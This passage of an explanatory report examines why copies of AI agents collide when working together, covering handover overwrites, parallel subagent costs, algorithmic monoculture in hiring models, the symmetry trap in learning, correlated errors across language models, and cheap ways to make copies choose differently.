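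When agents took turns in Mediratta and colleagues' tests, the second agent sometimes replaced the first agent's work. This happened in 15 percent of handovers, and the rate rose to 30 percent when the second agent was shown the history of earlier edits, apparently because agents often treated those edits as failed attempts at their own task.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which agents work in parallel and a manager assigns each task only once the work it depends on is finished. If an agent's branch conflicts with the main version, that agent has to download the latest version, resolve the conflict and submit its work again. On a test of building Python libraries, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 53 to 59 percent, but it cost about four times as much as a single agent and took more than twice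 as long.

Even with current models, extra copies often raise costs more than they improve quality. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate to copies of itself working in the same folder. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

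Delegation saved time when parts of a program could be tested separately. On one set of tasks, the agents that delegated had passed 47 percent of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17 percent for the single agent. When the tests needed a complete program, delegating gave no early lead. On hard tasks, the gain from delegation fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, probably because the newer model checked its own work more thoroughly when working alone.

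## Would a mix of different models collide less?

Operators can also run their agents on several models, so that the agents don't all favour the same answers. In the most direct test, two different models collided about a third as often as two copies of one model. However, more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Cheaper changes can also get copies to choose differently at least as well as mixing models does.

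### How a better shared ranking can do worse

People usually worry that algorithmic monoculture lets one flaw affect everyone at once, as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the alternatives.

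In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can make its own ranking or buy a more accurate one made by an algorithm. If both buy it, they get the same ranking, including the same errors.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. One standard way to describe an imperfect ranking, the Mallows model, gives each possible ranking a probability proportional to

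φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. Let φ be 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the people hired.

| Rankings | First firm to choose | Second firm to choose | Total |
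|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.466 | 1.000 | 2.466 |
| One uses each | 1.447 | 1.055 | 2.503 |

Together, the firms do worse when both use the algorithm than when neither does, and best when only one does. Yet each firm gains by using it, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses its own ranking, a firm averages 1.272 with the algorithm and 1.241 without it. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm averages 1.233 with it and 1.230 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

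The loss occurs only because the two firms can't hire the same person. If they could, each would get 1.466 with the shared algorithm instead of 1.429 without it. As it is, the second firm often has to settle for another candidate, and a separate ranking gives it a better one than the shared algorithm does.

To see why, suppose the second firm's own ranking is exactly as accurate as the first firm's. If the two rankings have the same favourite, the second firm falls back on its second choice, as it would with a shared ranking. If they have different favourites, it gets its first choice. The average benefit of a separate ranking is therefore

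P(favourites differ) × average(first choice − second choice, when favourites differ)

With φ at 2, this is 0.571 × 0.095, or 0.054. The algorithm's extra accuracy adds 0.037 for the first firm but nothing for the second, so the total falls by 0.017.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings have different first choices, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model of ranking errors always meets both conditions, but some other models do not, and in one of those, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

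The effect can be small. The total falls by less than 1 percent in the example above, and the algorithm would give the higher total if it put the best candidate first more than about 60.5 percent of the time. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's three-candidate example, the loss is about 4 percent. But collisions waste little in their model, because the second firm learns at once that a candidate has gone. Two agents that both spend hours on the same task lose much more.

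Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that separate rankings contain more information, but point out that one algorithm could combine them and do at least as well. They are unsure whether such an algorithm is practical to build. They also reject the common claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out either way.

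Firms can also avoid much of the loss by anticipating the clash. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that overall welfare can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm's output instead of just following it. Copies with a rule for dividing a list do something similar, because they keep the shared ranking but don't all start at the top.

### Why identical learners stay identical

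Copies can also get stuck together during training. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam et al., ICML 2026) studies agents that learn by gradient ascent, meaning they repeatedly adjust their parameters in whichever direction most increases their reward.

The anti-coordination game with two options shows how the trap works. If one agent picks A with probability p and the other with probability q, each can expect a payoff of

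p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The first agent's payoff changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p rises, and the second agent's at a rate of 1 − 2p as q rises. Suppose p and q both start at 0.9. Both rates are then −0.8, so the agents lower their probabilities by the same amount and stay identical. This continues until both probabilities reach 0.5, where both rates are zero, learning stops, and the agents collide half the time.

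A small difference between the agents changes the outcome. If p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, their rates of change are +0.02 and −0.02, so p rises and q falls. The gap grows at a rate proportional to its size until one agent always picks A and the other always picks B. Identical agents therefore converge on the point where both probabilities are 0.5, but agents that differ move away from it, which makes it a saddle point.

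The Price of Monoculture measures the welfare agents lose at this shared equilibrium. In the example, each agent earns 0.5 on average but could earn 1 if the two separated.

In this simple version, any difference eventually grows large enough to separate the agents. Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold, δ\*, for differences in the agents' architecture. Agents that differ by less remain in the trap, so nominally different designs may not be enough. They tested the theory on small learning agents, on language models playing repeated games of Hawk-Dove (a version of chicken), and on simulated firms deciding how much to produce. Behaviour changed sharply at the predicted thresholds.

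The derivation above describes learning, but the weights of deployed copies normally stay fixed while they work. It also assumes that both learners calculate exactly the same adjustment. If each estimated its own adjustment from different random games, the estimates would differ slightly and the learners could start to diverge. Copies that always choose the same option would do worse than copies in the trap, because they would collide every time.

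### How often different models collide

Ballestero and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on mixing, because they paired each of their 16 models with itself and with every other model. The table adds the agreement rates for these mixed pairs to those for copies and people.

| Request | Copies of one model | Two different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
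| Match the other player | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 9% | 4% |

When the players had to choose different options, using two models instead of one cut collisions from 27 to 9 percent, which closed most of the gap with people. The effective number of options rose from about 4 to 11.

But a large team usually has more agents than models, so it still contains many copies of the same model. If these averages applied to 30 agents choosing one name each, 30 copies of one model would produce about 117 matching pairs. Ten copies of each of three models would produce about 63, and 30 different models would still produce about 39.

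Much of the improvement may also come from avoiding the worst models. Gemma 3 27B collided with its own copies 93 percent of the time, which raises the average for copies a lot, while five of the 16 models did so only 11 to 14 percent of the time. An operator who ran copies of one of those five would do nearly as well as one who paired two models at random.

In general, the chance that two different models match is never more than the average of their match rates with their own copies. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the two models give to option k, the gap is

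½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Mixing two models can still cause more collisions than using copies of the more varied one. Suppose one model always picks A, while another picks A half the time and each of ten other options 5 percent of the time. Two copies of the second model pick the same option 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one copy of each model.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, also found that the best model for one agent may not be the best for a group. He had six small open-weight models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter. Players who gave the same answer split the point. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 68 percent, but with enough players, groups using Phi-3.5 scored higher. At high temperatures, Llama's added variety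 came mostly from wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 gave a wider range of correct ones.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Larger studies have compared models by their mistakes. A shared mistake is not a collision, but it suggests similarity more strongly than a shared correct answer does, because very different models may both answer correctly.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public sets of multiple-choice results and their own résumé-screening test. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

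| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture agreed 8 points more often. But models that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation.

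More accurate models also agreed with each other more. If two models were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, their predicted agreement was 5 points higher on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 points higher on HELM.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

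Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. Correcting for this matters because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect similarities that don't show in the final answers.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity rose with accuracy. This may be because developers compete on the same tests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that a shared scoring system can push developers towards the same mix of capabilities even if their technologies differ.

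Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such measures don't account for some questions being harder than others. Two unrelated models can look related because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Adjusting for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement in the data Kim and colleagues used, and made some of it slightly negative.

However, the adjustment may remove too much, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess similarity until they added other developers' models to the data. They could not determine which explanation was right.

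This dispute matters less for collisions, which depend on how often agents actually choose the same option, not how often they should. If a task has one obvious name, two unrelated models can still both choose it.

Results from 2026 suggest that using models from different developers often reduces the correlation between their errors only modestly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this correlation in 15 models from nine families. It was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors by leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07.

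These correlations measure whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they would choose the same branch name. Ballestero and colleagues found that models can choose different answers fairly well when a question has many valid answers and the prompt rewards them for differing. Without that reward, different models still agreed 37 percent of the time, so mixing models helps less when agents don't know they need to differ.

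### What a mix costs

Mixing models makes it harder for agents to agree. When players had to make the same choice in Ballestero and colleagues' test, mixing models reduced agreement from 72 to 53 percent. A team may need its agents to agree on some choices and differ on others, for example by using one file format while working on different files. The operator of a mixed team would then have to state the format instead of relying on the agents to choose the same one.

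Agents on different models also differ in ability. An operator who pairs leading and open-weight judges because their correlation is low may give part of the work to a weaker model. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. A random selection of models would have been more varied, but the recent models' accuracy outweighed their similarity.

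Some operators mix models to get better answers as well as fewer collisions, but the gain in accuracy is often small. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model without a good way to predict which one would be right on each question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick the correct answer.

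A mix of models is also harder to test. An operator with one model has only one kind of pair to test, but with five models there are 15, counting each model paired with its own copies, and replacing one model means retesting five of them. Hedden and Raghavan similarly point out, in favour of a single hiring algorithm, that the cause of discrimination is easier to find when one ranking determines every outcome than when many rankings interact.

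### Cheaper ways to make copies differ

Ballestero and colleagues also tested a procedure that can make agents choose different answers without a second model. They asked each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as existed, and then choose one at random. The table compares this with telling the models to differ.

| Procedure | Copies of one model collide | Two different models collide |
|---|---|---|
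| Both try to differ | 27% | 9% |
| Both list answers and pick one at random | 12% | 4% |
| One tries to differ, the other picks from a list | 4% | 3% |

Two copies of one model that followed different procedures collided less than half as often as two different models that both tried to differ. Once the procedures differed, adding a second model had almost no effect on collisions. However, the operator has to assign each copy a procedure, and a larger team would need more than two procedures.

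Other cheap changes vary widely in how well they work.

- **Wording.** In Raghavan's Scattergories tests, rewording a prompt changed a model's order of preference among answers much less than switching to another model did. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models and found that varying the prompts produced some diversity.
- **Personas.** Copies with different personas still collided more than people did. When Ballestero and colleagues averaged over all pairs of models, personas did not reduce collisions, and they made it harder for the models to match.
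- **Knowing about the copy.** Telling models that they faced an identical copy lowered collisions by only 2 percentage points on average, which could be chance. Models without built-in reasoning improved significantly.
- **Information.** In DivvyBench, showing two copies the targets in different orders helped them divide the targets far more than replacing one copy with a different model did. Labels with a rule for using them worked at least as well.
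- **Tools.** None of these experiments gave copies different tools while keeping everything else the same. A tool that supplies each copy with its own random number works well if the prompt says exactly how to use the number.

An operator who controls all the agents can therefore usually start with labels and a rule, and add other models only if there is another reason to. Collisions are harder to prevent when the agents belong to different people, because nobody can assign the labels. Their owners may still have a reason to choose different models, since an answer is worth less when many others give it. In Raghavan's theoretical model, stronger competition leads users to produce more varied answers. The answers are still less varied than would be best for the group, but the users' total payoff is always at least half the maximum.
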